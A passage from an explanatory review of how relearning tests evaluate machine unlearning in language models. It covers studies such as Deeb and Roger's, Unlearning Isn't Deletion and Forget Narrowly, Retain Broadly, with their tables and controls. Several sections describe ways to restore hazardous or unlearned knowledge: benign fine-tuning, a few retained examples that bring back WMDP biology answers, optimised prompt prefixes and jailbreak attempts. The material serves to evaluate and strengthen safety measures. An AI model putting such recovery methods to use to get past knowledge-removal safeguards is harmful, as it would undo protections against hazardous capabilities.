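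Deeb and Roger also checked for leakage directly. They trained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others that it had never learned. Its best score was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. On a 157-question test, the best of a dozen or so attempts would score about six points above 25% by chance. However, leakage can occur even between facts that look unrelated. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that training a model on multiple-choice questions about some TOFU authors improved its answers about other TOFU authors it had never encountered.

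The relearning data also has to exclude the retained facts used in the test. Otherwise the model will be retrained on those facts but not on the unlearned facts it is tested on, and the difference will again look like selective removal. The relearning data should come from other retained authors.

### How budget and learning rate affect the verdict

Too little relearning makes a suppressed fact look erased, while too much can damage the model again or, if the data contain clues, teach it the answers. The learning rate matters for the same reasons. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* sets the learning rate for relearning at least as high as the highest used in any unlearning run, and ensures that every model reaches more than 90% accuracy on the retained data it is relearning. Without such a check, a researcher cannot tell whether the forget facts failed to return because they were gone or because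 relearning had hardly changed the model.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* shows how much the result of a relearning test depends on the relearning data. In its main experiments, relearning on as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance. It then tested a version of gradient difference that updates only selected weights, and used less helpful data for relearning. Relearning on half the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set from 37.8% to 46.9%. In a second run, relearning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. The paper calls these losses "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because the model might have recovered more with stronger relearning.

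A researcher can continue training until recovery levels off, instead of fixing the amount of training in advance. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) trained for two epochs, by which time average recovery had stopped rising for both unlearning methods it tracked.

Unequal amounts of training can also distort comparisons between kinds of relearning data. BLUR trained on each of its three grades of data for one epoch, but the grades differ in size, so the larger sets gave the model more updates. Yoon and colleagues reran the comparison with the same number of steps for every set, tested the model after every step and reported the highest score. Most of the apparent advantage of closely related topics disappeared.

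Reporting the highest score avoids missing a brief peak, but it also favors scores that are high by chance. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested after each of six epochs and reported the best result, so each unlearned model had many chances to score well. The control and the reference need the same number of chances. Alternatively, researchers can choose the checkpoint using half of the held-out facts and report its score on the other half.

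### How much returns, and how fast

Final recovery is the share of lost items that the model answers correctly once relearning has levelled off. It works well when the tested items are held out of relearning, but when the model relearns the whole forget set, the speed of relearning is more informative. Comparing this speed with the retrained reference's is equivalent to Ebbinghaus's savings measure, where the baseline is a learner who has no memory of the list.

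Researchers used to measure relearning time in seconds, which depends on the hardware. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* adds up the excess error over the steps of relearning instead:

delay = Σ (E_t − E*), for t = 0 to K.

Here E_t is the error on the forget set after t steps, and E* is the error of a model fully trained on that set. Suppose E* is 5% and two models start at 80%. The first model's errors are 80, 30, 10, 5 and 5, so its delay is 75 + 25 + 5 = 105. The second model's errors are 80, 70, 50, 25 and 5, so its delay is 205. Both models start and end with the same error, but the first relearned much faster.

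The delay also depends on where the model starts. If gradient ascent has pushed the model's performance below the reference, the model has more to recover, even if it learns just as quickly. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets every curve to zero at the start of relearning and compares the gains with those of a retrained model, but a model that starts lower also has more room to improve.

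*OpenUnlearning* compares gains as a ratio:

r = improvement of the reference / improvement of the unlearned model.

If the same training on the forget set raises the reference's score by 40 points and the unlearned model's by 60, the ratio r is 40/60, or 0.67. A value below 1 means the unlearned model regained the material faster. *OpenUnlearning* uses the ratio, capped at 1, to check whether a metric can be trusted when it initially indicates successful unlearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that handle both images and text, and matches the training budgets.

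Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, since recovery in 50 steps could mean either that the knowledge was hidden or that it is easy to learn. Comparing the model with a retrained reference, where one exists, addresses this objection. The comparison does not help with methods designed to slow fine-tuning, which can delay relearning without removing any knowledge. A model that relearns more slowly than the reference may just be harder to train, so a longer delay is not always better evidence of unlearning.

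### What the outcomes mean

The table assumes that the unlearning run made the model lose both groups of facts, and that the model was then retrained on other retained facts.

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retained facts return, forget facts do not | Selective removal | The forget facts may have been more fragile to begin with, or hidden in a way that this training does not undo |
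| Both return | The forget facts were not erased | The cause may be general forgetting, suppression or both |
| Neither returns | Lasting damage, or relearning that was too weak | Whether the method was selective at all |

When only the retained facts return, the control run can show whether the forget facts were just more fragile, but it cannot rule out every kind of hiding. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss knowledge if an unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the model.

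When both groups return, we can't tell from the recovery whether suppression or general forgetting caused the loss, because general forgetting is often as reversible as suppression. A model could even lose the retained facts through general forgetting and the forget facts through suppression, then recover both.

A linear network makes the ambiguity easier to see. Suppose forgetting has moved the weights away from their trained values by a vector d. A fact with key x then has an error of x · d. Relearning other facts until their errors are zero removes the part of d that lies along their keys. The error on the unpractised fact becomes

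x · (I − P)d,

where I is the identity matrix and P is the projection onto the relearned keys. If d is random drift, the average squared error falls from s²‖x‖² to s²‖(I − P)x‖², where s² is the variance of the drift in each weight. The unpractised fact therefore improves on average if its key overlaps with the relearned ones.

Psychologists call this effect free-lunch learning. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and then had time to forget them. When they relearned some of the positions, they also recovered others they had not practised again. No one had tried to remove or suppress what they had learned, so this kind of recovery is not evidence of suppression.

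Now suppose that the weights moved because of gradient ascent on Pell's birthplace, so that d = −c x for some positive c. The size of the error on that fact is c‖x‖² before relearning and c‖(I − P)x‖² afterwards. Relearning repairs the damage to the part of Pell's key that is shared with the relearned keys and leaves the damage to the part specific to him. If nearly all of his key is shared, nearly all of the answer returns, even though the gradient ascent targeted him directly.

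The result is less ambiguous when the researcher also knows what the model had lost before relearning. If it had lost the facts it was meant to forget but hardly any similar, unrehearsed facts it was meant to keep, general forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

When neither group returns, the model may be too damaged to learn. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a model's accuracy on the forget set dropped to 9.1% after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000005, then returned to 80.0% after relearning. A second model, unlearned at six times that learning rate, dropped to zero and recovered to only 2.1%, even though it was retrained on the same texts used in the test. The second model has lost the target knowledge, but it can't be used to judge how selectively the method removed it.

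The result also depends on how the weights changed. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that if a linear network forgets because its weights shrink towards zero, relearning some facts makes it worse at the others. Some unlearning methods deliberately shrink the weights, so unpractised facts may fail to return whether or not they were in the forget set.

### The 200 facts after relearning

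In the earlier example, the model knew 100 forget facts and 100 retained facts. The researcher now trains both the unlearned model and the control briefly on facts about other retained novelists, and finds these losses:

| | Forget facts lost before relearning | Forget facts lost after | Retained facts lost before | Retained facts lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 80 | 30 | 45 | 5 |
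| Control run | 60 | 10 | 40 | 4 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that relearning does not make either model lose any fact it could still recall. The unlearned model has then recovered 50 of its 80 lost forget facts (62.5%) and 40 of its 45 lost retained facts (89%). The control has recovered 50 of its 60 lost forget facts (83%) and 36 of its 40 lost retained facts (90%).

The reference model, which never learned the forget facts, answers 4 of them correctly both before and after relearning, so the relearning data did not teach it the answers or make them easier to guess. The unlearned model is therefore unlikely to have learned its 50 recovered facts from that data.

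Those 50 facts had not been erased, but their return doesn't show why the model stopped giving the answers. The control also lost 50 forget facts temporarily, without any unlearning objective, so ordinary forgetting could account for a loss of that size. The case for ordinary forgetting would be stronger if both models lost largely the same 50 facts. If the control had lost only 10 forget facts in total, ordinary forgetting would explain little of the temporary loss, and suppression would be more likely.

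The lasting losses can be compared in the same way as the losses before relearning:

selective remainder = (30 − 10) − (5 − 4) = 19 points.

The unlearned model still lacks 20 more forget facts than the control, and one more retained fact. Subtracting that small difference in general damage leaves a 19-point loss that is specific to the forget set and remains after relearning. If both models still lack the same 8 forget facts and the same 2 retained facts, and we treat the facts as independent, the 95% interval is about 9 to 29 points.

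The remainder is slightly larger than the selective excess before relearning, which was 15 points, because the difference between the two models' forget-set losses stayed at 20 facts while the difference between their retained losses shrank from five facts to one. Relearning can also make a comparison informative when both runs initially lose nearly everything, because a difference between them can appear once the models recover some of the facts.

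A perfect method would leave the model answering only the 4 forget facts that the reference gets right, a loss of 96. With the same retained losses as the control, its selective remainder would be 96 − 10 = 86 points. The method in the example achieved 19 points, or about 22% of that, although it would have appeared to remove 80 of the 100 facts in a test straight after unlearning.

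## Do unlearned facts come back after training on other material?

In published relearning tests, some unlearned models recover almost everything after training on material that contains none of the forgotten text, while others recover very little. Much of the difference seems to depend on how badly unlearning had damaged the model overall.

### Four kinds of forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, classifies unlearning runs with two measurements. Let E(θ, T) be the accuracy of a model with weights θ on a test set T. If the weights are θ₀ at the start, θ_u after unlearning and θ_r after relearning, then

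Δ_u(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θ_u, T)

is the accuracy lost through unlearning, and

Δ_r(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θ_r, T)

is the part still missing after relearning. Forgetting counts as catastrophic if Δ_u is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and as non-catastrophic if it is near zero on the retain set. It counts as reversible if Δ_r on the forget set is near zero.

Most of the experiments used Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and made it unlearn computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Some runs had a single unlearning request, while others had up to 100 in a row, each with new texts. The table gives one example of each, with accuracy in per cent.

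| Regime | Example | Forget set: original, unlearned, relearned | Retain set: original, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with KL term | 78.9, 71.0, about 77 | 65.5, 58.5 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, learning rate 0.000005 | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, learning rate 0.00003 | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0 |
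| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | 50 requests, gradient difference on selected weights | 78.9, 37.8, 46.9 | 65.5, 55.9 |

The first three models relearned on the forget set, and the fourth on half of the retain set. The definitions set no thresholds, so the labels involve some judgement. In the first example, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on the forget set and 7.0 on the retain set. A single unlearning request with plain gradient ascent, at the lowest learning rate tested, lowered accuracy by 13.5 and 11.5 points, respectively. These losses are mild, but they are nearly as large on the retain set as on the forget set.

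The accuracy score is also hard to interpret. For abstracts and code, it is presumably the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and a model can predict many of those without having seen the particular text. A score near zero therefore means the model can no longer write English or code. When the score returns to 79%, much of the gain may come from the model regaining this general ability, and the study has no retrained reference model to measure how much.

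### Results by method

The table gives accuracies for the study's six main methods after 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, followed by relearning on all the forgotten texts. The last method trains the model to predict random tokens in place of the forgotten text.

| Method | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
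| Gradient ascent | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Gradient difference | 3.6 | 3.1 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 9.1 | 6.2 | 81.1 | 64.8 |
| NPO | about 50 | 52.3 | 82.7 | 65.5 |
| NPO with KL term | 77.6 | 64.3 | 83.8 | 65.6 |
| Random tokens | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80.8 | 65.3 |

All three versions of gradient ascent and the random-token method destroyed the model's ability to predict any text, and relearning restored it. NPO was somewhat selective, reducing accuracy by more than a third on the forget set and by a fifth on the retain set. The model trained using NPO with a KL term had forgotten almost nothing, so its high score after relearning is not evidence of recovery.

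Gradient difference has a narrow range of useful settings. After 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 0.000003, accuracy was still 78.8% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set, so the method had no effect. Raising the learning rate to 0.000005 made the model collapse.

At a learning rate of 0.00003, relearning appears to do harm. After only six requests at this rate, gradient difference had barely changed the model, which still scored 77.0% on the forget set. Training on the forgotten texts then lowered that score to 61.6% and cut accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 37.8% to 7.3%. A procedure that can damage a nearly intact model is a poor test of whether a damaged one can recover, so some losses that *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* calls irreversible may come partly from the relearning step. This concern applies less to gradient ascent after 100 requests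 at the same rate, because that model had already collapsed completely before relearning.

The same study made Qwen2.5-7B unlearn a set of mathematics problems and then tested it on GSM8K, a separate set. Six unlearning requests, using gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000003, reduced its accuracy from 80.1% to zero. Relearning on the unlearned problems raised it to 83.2%. After 100 requests at 0.000005, accuracy fell to zero and stayed there despite relearning, whereas Yi-6B recovered its text prediction after unlearning with the same settings. Settings that cause reversible loss on one model and task can therefore cause lasting loss on another.

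### Relearning from three sources

The most relevant experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* retrains an unlearned Yi-6B model on forgotten texts, retained texts or unrelated texts, in amounts from 10% to 100% of the size of the forget set. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000006 had reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero over 100 unlearning requests.

| Amount of relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
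|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on retained texts restored 96% of the original accuracy on the forget set, and even training on unrelated texts restored 83%. Training on the forgotten texts restored accuracy much faster, but those texts contain the material being tested.

A simpler explanation than gradient ascent merely hiding what it targets is that the model had lost its general ability to predict text, and practice on any text restored it. Gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on retained texts to 6% at the slightly lower rate of 0.000005, so the damage at 0.000006 was almost certainly general too. The experiment is good evidence that much of what gradient ascent removes at these settings is general and reversible. It is weaker evidence about particular facts, because a model might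 relearn how abstracts are written and still lack the detail someone wanted removed.

The study also tested ways to restore the same model without retraining it. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision, rewording the prompts, adding a jailbreak and showing five forgotten examples in the prompt all left accuracy below 0.1%. A better prompt might recover a single suppressed fact, but it could not help this model, which no longer produced language.

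### A possible exception

In the example of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, the study combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that estimates which weights matter most for unlearning and updates only those. The next table shows how much of the lost accuracy each of the three models tested regained.

| Model and relearning data | Forget set: points lost | Share regained | Retain set: points lost | Share regained |
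|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, retained text | 41.1 | 22% | 9.6 | 25% |
| Yi-6B, unrelated text | 51.1 | 7% | 14.1 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, unrelated text | 29.8 | 16% | 6.5 | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B, unrelated text | 33.8 | 21% | 10.0 | 28% |

Unlearning was selective here, since scores fell three to five times as many points on the forget set as on the retain set. But the relearning was weak. In the first run, the model recovered about the same share of its loss on each set, and three quarters of the retain-set loss remained even after training on retained text. Only Qwen3-8B-Base shows a clear gap between the two shares, and its retain-set score had fallen just 6.5 points.

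Four other methods, which the study tested at the high rate of 0.00003, give better evidence of a lasting, uneven loss. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. UnDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of targeted tokens. AltPO rewards alternative answers and penalises the original ones, and PDU maximises forgetting within a set limit on damage to the retain set.

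| Method | Forget set: unlearned, relearned | Retain set: unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 2.3, 45.5 | 5.1, 56.8 |
| UnDIAL | 7.9, 61.3 | 18.4, 60.2 |
| AltPO | 4.8, 52.4 | 11.6, 58.7 |
| PDU | 1.6, 41.2 | 4.8, 54.9 |

If the models started from Yi-6B's usual scores of 78.9% and 65.5%, they regained 83–89% of what they had lost on the retain set and 51–75% of what they had lost on the forget set. Relearning appears to have used the forgotten texts, as in the main experiments, and this should have helped the forget set more. So part of the loss was specific to the forget set and survived relearning.

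That does not make it successful unlearning. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would probably predict more than 41–61% of their tokens, since the original model predicted 65.5% on the retained texts. The methods may have made the model worse at this material than if it had never seen it.

### What changes inside the model

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also measured changes in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text. One measure finds the two directions in which each layer's activations vary most in the original model, then calculates how far the average activation has moved along them. For a model with L layers, the mean distance is

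D = (1/L) Σ √(a_i² + b_i²),

where a_i and b_i are the movements along the two directions in layer i.

The distance can separate runs that accuracy cannot. These are the results for Yi-6B after 100 requests with gradient ascent:

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Distance on forget set | Distance on retain set | Forget accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
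| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 80.0 |
| 0.00003 | about 0 | 133 | 121 | 2.1 |

All three models looked broken after unlearning, but the one that could not recover had moved more than ten times as far as the other two. The distances on the retain set are nearly as large as those on the forget set, which again suggests general damage.

Two other measures gave similar results. The first, which compares the pattern of similarities among a layer's activations before and after unlearning, stayed high in models that could recover. The second, Fisher information, estimates how strongly each weight affects the predictions. In models that could not recover, many weights had lost most of their influence, and relearning did not restore it.

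The study offers a rough explanation. Suppose two linear layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and unlearning changes them by E₁ and E₂. The combined layers then compute

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁.

Doubling both changes doubles the two middle terms but quadruples the last one. At low learning rates, the model's behaviour changes mainly through the middle terms, each of which involves a change to one layer. At high rates, the interactions between layers matter more, and the study suggests that they make recovery harder. The expansion shows only that these interactions grow faster than the single-layer terms, not that they make recovery harder.

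The same distance can also mean different things in different models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the forget set recovered from 48.4% to 77.0% after a shift of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's stayed near zero after a shift of 34. Even within the Llama model, a larger shift can go with higher accuracy after relearning. NPO at a learning rate of 0.00006 produced a shift of 1.3, and relearning brought accuracy to 43.6%. Gradient ascent at 0.000005 produced a shift of 2.6, and accuracy returned to 77.2%. The measure may help to compare runs of one method on one model, but it cannot show that knowledge is gone.

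### Image classifiers with a true reference

Siddiqui and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using image classifiers small enough to retrain. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 labelled pictures in ten categories. For the forget set, they chose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, because a model that has not trained on such pictures often misclassifies them.

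The choice of pictures matters because a classifier that has never seen a typical aeroplane picture will still recognise it. The retrained reference model scored almost perfectly on typical pictures, so unlearning them should change nothing. It scored just under 50% on the unusual ones, which made it possible to measure what the original model had memorised.

After unlearning, several methods also scored about 50% on the unusual pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models on the retain set alone, for ten epochs in most tests. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed at about 50% after the same training. Training on the retained pictures was therefore not enough to learn the missing labels, so the unlearned models must have kept something from their earlier training.

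General forgetting probably doesn't explain this case. The models in the main examples kept about 90% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so they had not suffered the broad collapse seen in Yi-6B. They lost little besides the chosen pictures and then recovered those, as we would expect from suppression.

The effect also appeared when the forget set contained 500 unusual pictures from all ten categories rather than only aeroplanes, and with a larger network and other image collections. It was weaker when the models trained on unseen test pictures instead of the retain set. Training again on the retained pictures seems to help restore the forgotten ones, perhaps because the model originally learned them all together.

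Forgetting caused by training on other data, as in catastrophic forgetting, can be harder to reverse than forgetting caused by a targeted method. Models that were only trained further on the retain set, with a penalty that shrank their weights, resisted recovery better than models trained with methods that explicitly targeted the forget set, such as random relabelling. Without the penalty, further training did not make the models forget the pictures at all. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to how far the weights move from their original values, because the models whose weights moved least recovered most easily.

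Some of this carries over to language models, because the argument doesn't depend on images. The experiment shows that a network can match the reference on the forget set while still storing what it was meant to lose, and that training on retained data can reveal this. An unusual aeroplane is also comparable to Ansgar Pell's birthplace, since a model can't work out either from general knowledge.

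The size of the effect may differ in language models. The classifier had seen every picture 300 times, whereas a TOFU model sees each fact five times, so the classifier's memory was probably much stronger. Relearning also used nearly all the original training data, which nobody could do with a large language model. And a picture has one label, while a language model may hold a fact in several forms and infer it from other facts.

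### Recovery from loosely related text

Language models can recover specific content too. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of harmless, loosely related text, a method they call benign relearning. After training on general information about the Harry Potter series, a model reproduced passages from the books that it was supposed to have lost. Training on public medical articles brought back answers about biological weapons.

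The book example is stronger evidence than the medical one, because the medical articles might have supplied part of the answers. A summary of the series can teach a model who the characters are, but not the exact wording of a page.

Hu and colleagues also built a synthetic case from lists of common names in which one pair kept appearing together. After the model had unlearned the pair, training it on text with only the first name made it produce the second again. This worked better when the original lists had repeated the pair more often, which fits the earlier finding by Krishnan and colleagues that frequent facts are harder to remove from models.

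### Runs in which little comes back

Other experiments found much less recovery. *Unlearning That Lasts* introduced JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. After 400 unlearning steps, models treated with JensUn recovered little of the forgotten material when they were trained on separate topics or on the retain set, while models treated with competing methods recovered more.

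A later paper from the same group, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, gave several methods a harder test. The forget set consisted of 100 real facts on four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The test used dozens of questions per fact, including reversed and indirect ones, and a fact counted as known if any answer revealed it. The unlearned models then trained for ten epochs on the retain questions used during unlearning.

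| Model and method | Forget facts known: original, unlearned, relearned | Retain questions answered: original, unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, gradient difference | 95, 38, 62 | 43.6, 57.6, 97.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NPO | 95, 35, 51 | 43.6, 93.8, 98.9 |
| Ministral-3-3B, gradient difference | 88, 36, 53 | 48.8, 58.4, 94.4 |
| Ministral-3-3B, NPO | 88, 62, 54 | 48.8, 72.7, 91.8 |
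| Qwen3.5-9B, gradient difference | 89, 53, 57 | 47.4, 49.5, 93.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, NPO | 89, 43, 39 | 47.4, 71.7, 97.7 |

In the last row, the score on retained questions rose from 71.7% to 97.7% between unlearning and relearning, while the number of forget facts known fell from 43 to 39. These figures could easily mislead, because they make it look as if the retained facts came back and the forgotten ones did not, which would indicate selective removal.

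But the original model answered only 47.4% of those retained questions, and it had not lost them during unlearning. The NPO run included ordinary training on the retain set, which taught the model answers it had never known, and relearning taught it the rest. Because the increase is new learning, the table cannot show whether lost retained facts return.

A separate set of retained questions, which the models never trained on, is a better measure of how much unlearning damaged other knowledge. On Qwen3.5-9B, NPO lowered the score on these questions from 52.0% to 49.0%. The score fell more on the questions closest to the forgotten topics, such as facts about the shuttle Challenger unrelated to the disaster, from 40.0% to 30.7%. The paper reports these scores only before relearning.

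Still, the result is evidence against general forgetting as the main cause in this run. The model lost 46 of the 89 forget facts it had known but only a small part of its other knowledge, and intensive practice on related questions brought back none of the loss overall. The practice used the same question formats as the test, and Yoon and colleagues found this kind of relearning to be the most effective. But the missing facts could still be in the model in a form that this training does not recover.

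The other rows are less favourable to the methods. On Llama, gradient difference regained 24 of the 57 facts it had lost, and NPO regained 16 of 60. JensUn also did worse than its first tests suggested. After relearning, the number of known facts rose from 8 to 18 on Llama, from 20 to 45 on Ministral and from 4 to 20 on Qwen. With JensUn++, an improved version, the number rose from 8 to 11 on Llama and from 10 to 12 on Qwen, but from 0 to 23 on Ministral.

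The study also tested unlearning the four topics one after another, so each later run acted as training on other material for the topics already unlearned. With JensUn++ on Llama, none of the facts about the first three topics had returned by the end. After NPO, the model retained 80% of the facts about the Salem trials, compared with 100% at the start. A score taken at the end cannot show whether those facts had returned or had never been unlearned.

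### Why the results differ

The table below covers only language models that were retrained on retained data. The middle column shows how much of its original accuracy on retained material each model kept after unlearning.

| Run | Retained accuracy kept | Share of forget-set loss regained |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, 100 requests | About 10% or less | 96% |
| Ministral-3-3B, gradient difference | 74% | 33% |
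| Yi-6B, gradient difference with WAGLE | 85% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, gradient difference | 85% | 11% |
| Ministral-3-3B, NPO | 89% | None overall |
| Llama-3.2-3B, gradient difference | 92% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, NPO | 94% | None overall |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NPO | 95% | 27% |

The model that had lost nearly all of its abilities regained almost all of them. In the models that had kept most of their abilities, this kind of training reversed less than half of the loss. This pattern would be expected if training on retained data mainly repairs general damage. However, among the less damaged models, recovery does not clearly increase with damage, and the scores measure different things. Predicting the next token of an abstract partly tests general language ability, while naming the launch pad used by Challenger tests knowledge of a particular fact.

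Whether relearning restores unlearned facts depends on the strength of the unlearning run. On Yi-6B, a weak run of gradient difference caused no loss, a stronger one caused a loss that relearning reversed, and a still stronger one caused a loss that relearning did not reverse. Two studies can therefore use the same method and reach opposite conclusions because their learning rates fall on different sides of a threshold.

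The learning rate for relearning may also matter. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used 0.00001 for Llama, 0.000005 for Qwen and 0.000002 for Ministral. Llama had the highest rate and, for both gradient difference and NPO, recovered the largest share of what it had lost. But this test used only one rate per model, so the difference in recovery could equally come from the models themselves.

The image classifiers do not fit the pattern in the table, because they had kept most of their accuracy and still recovered almost completely. Their long training may have stored the forgotten pictures more firmly, and the vulnerable methods had changed their weights only slightly. Facts could remain hidden in a largely intact language model in the same way. The relearning runs on real facts used at most a few thousand questions, far less data than the nearly complete training set used to recover the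 pictures.

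## Does recovery prove that the knowledge was still in the model?

An unlearned model may give a lost answer again after relearning because the answer survived in its weights, because the relearning data supplied it, or because the model guessed. Recovery is good evidence of survival only if researchers have ruled out the other two explanations, each of which needs its own control.

| Objection | Control that answers it |
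|---|---|
| Relearning taught the model the answers | Test facts that are independent of the relearning data, and give the same training to a model that never knew them |
| Relearning restored a way of answering, not the facts | Ask for answers that no one could infer from the form of the question |
| The score rose without the knowledge | Read the model's written answers, and track its accuracy on other subjects |
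| Nothing returned because relearning was too weak or the model was broken | Try the same relearning on a model known to be hiding facts, and check that the unlearned model still works |

### Relearning may teach the answers

In their 2025 critique of unlearning tests, Feng and colleagues argue that training on retained data can teach a model about the forget set even when the two sets are about different people. They generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it can't have known any of the authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still improved significantly.

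The invented biographies must have something in common that helps a model answer the questions. GPT-4 wrote all of them, and a model that sees enough correct answers may learn what sort of answer GPT-4 tends to give. Phi-1.5 may also simply have got better at multiple-choice questions, which small models often handle badly. Both kinds of improvement would look like recovery in a relearning test on TOFU, even though neither involves remembering an author.

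The same paper cites a result that this objection can hardly explain. Łucki and colleagues used RMU to make a model unlearn hazardous biology, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five retained examples brought it back to 62.4%, even though five examples cannot contain the answers to nearly 1,300 questions.

Feng and colleagues extend their objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had also searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, made an unlearned model answer about 55% of the biology questions correctly. Specifying that many answers, with four options each, takes about

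1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits,

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it could not have encoded the answers to the rest. In a follow-up test, Feng and colleagues overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to the biology questions, then used seven of those questions to find a string that worked on the copy. The same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some answers may have leaked from the overfitted copy into the string, but the string may also have helped the original model use knowledge it already contained.

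They recommend that every test of this kind state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add to the model. For relearning, the budget has to depend on what the training data reveal, because the weights can absorb far more information than any short relearning set contains.

### Testing facts that reveal nothing about each other

Deeb and Roger designed their test around this objection. Their definition of removal excludes anything a model could work out from general knowledge. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The model has lost the fact completely if

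I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would be the same apart from random variation in training.

No one can calculate this directly for a language model. Deeb and Roger estimate it by making a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retraining it on some of them, and testing it on the rest. They used four datasets:

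| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the twentieth century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, sorted into ten subject groups with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity, chosen to overlap as little as possible | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

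In each run, Llama 3 8B was retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on all the wrong answers to each question. The main results come from runs that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

For the three pretrained datasets, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% relative to an original model given the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the Years dataset, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining even when RMU had reduced accuracy on retained material to 25%.

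Only the birthdays were tested on a model that had never learned the facts. The other datasets can't have this control, because no version of Llama 3 was trained without text about the twentieth century. The 88% figure therefore depends on the judgement that the pretrained facts are independent of each other. That is easy to accept for the Years dataset, since knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. It is less certain for MMLU, where training on one subject might improve a model's reasoning on another.

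An August 2026 audit of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct largely avoided the problem of overlap by retraining them on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which can't have taught them biology. The RMU-unlearned version's score on WMDP's biology questions still rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model.

### The corrected birthday result

In the first version of their paper, Deeb and Roger reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer for the machine learning conference ICLR then asked about repeated names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. A model that only guesses has a recovery rate of at least 25%, so retraining recovered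 little or nothing after the first two methods.

Birthdays were easier to remove than dates from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger suspect this is because fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

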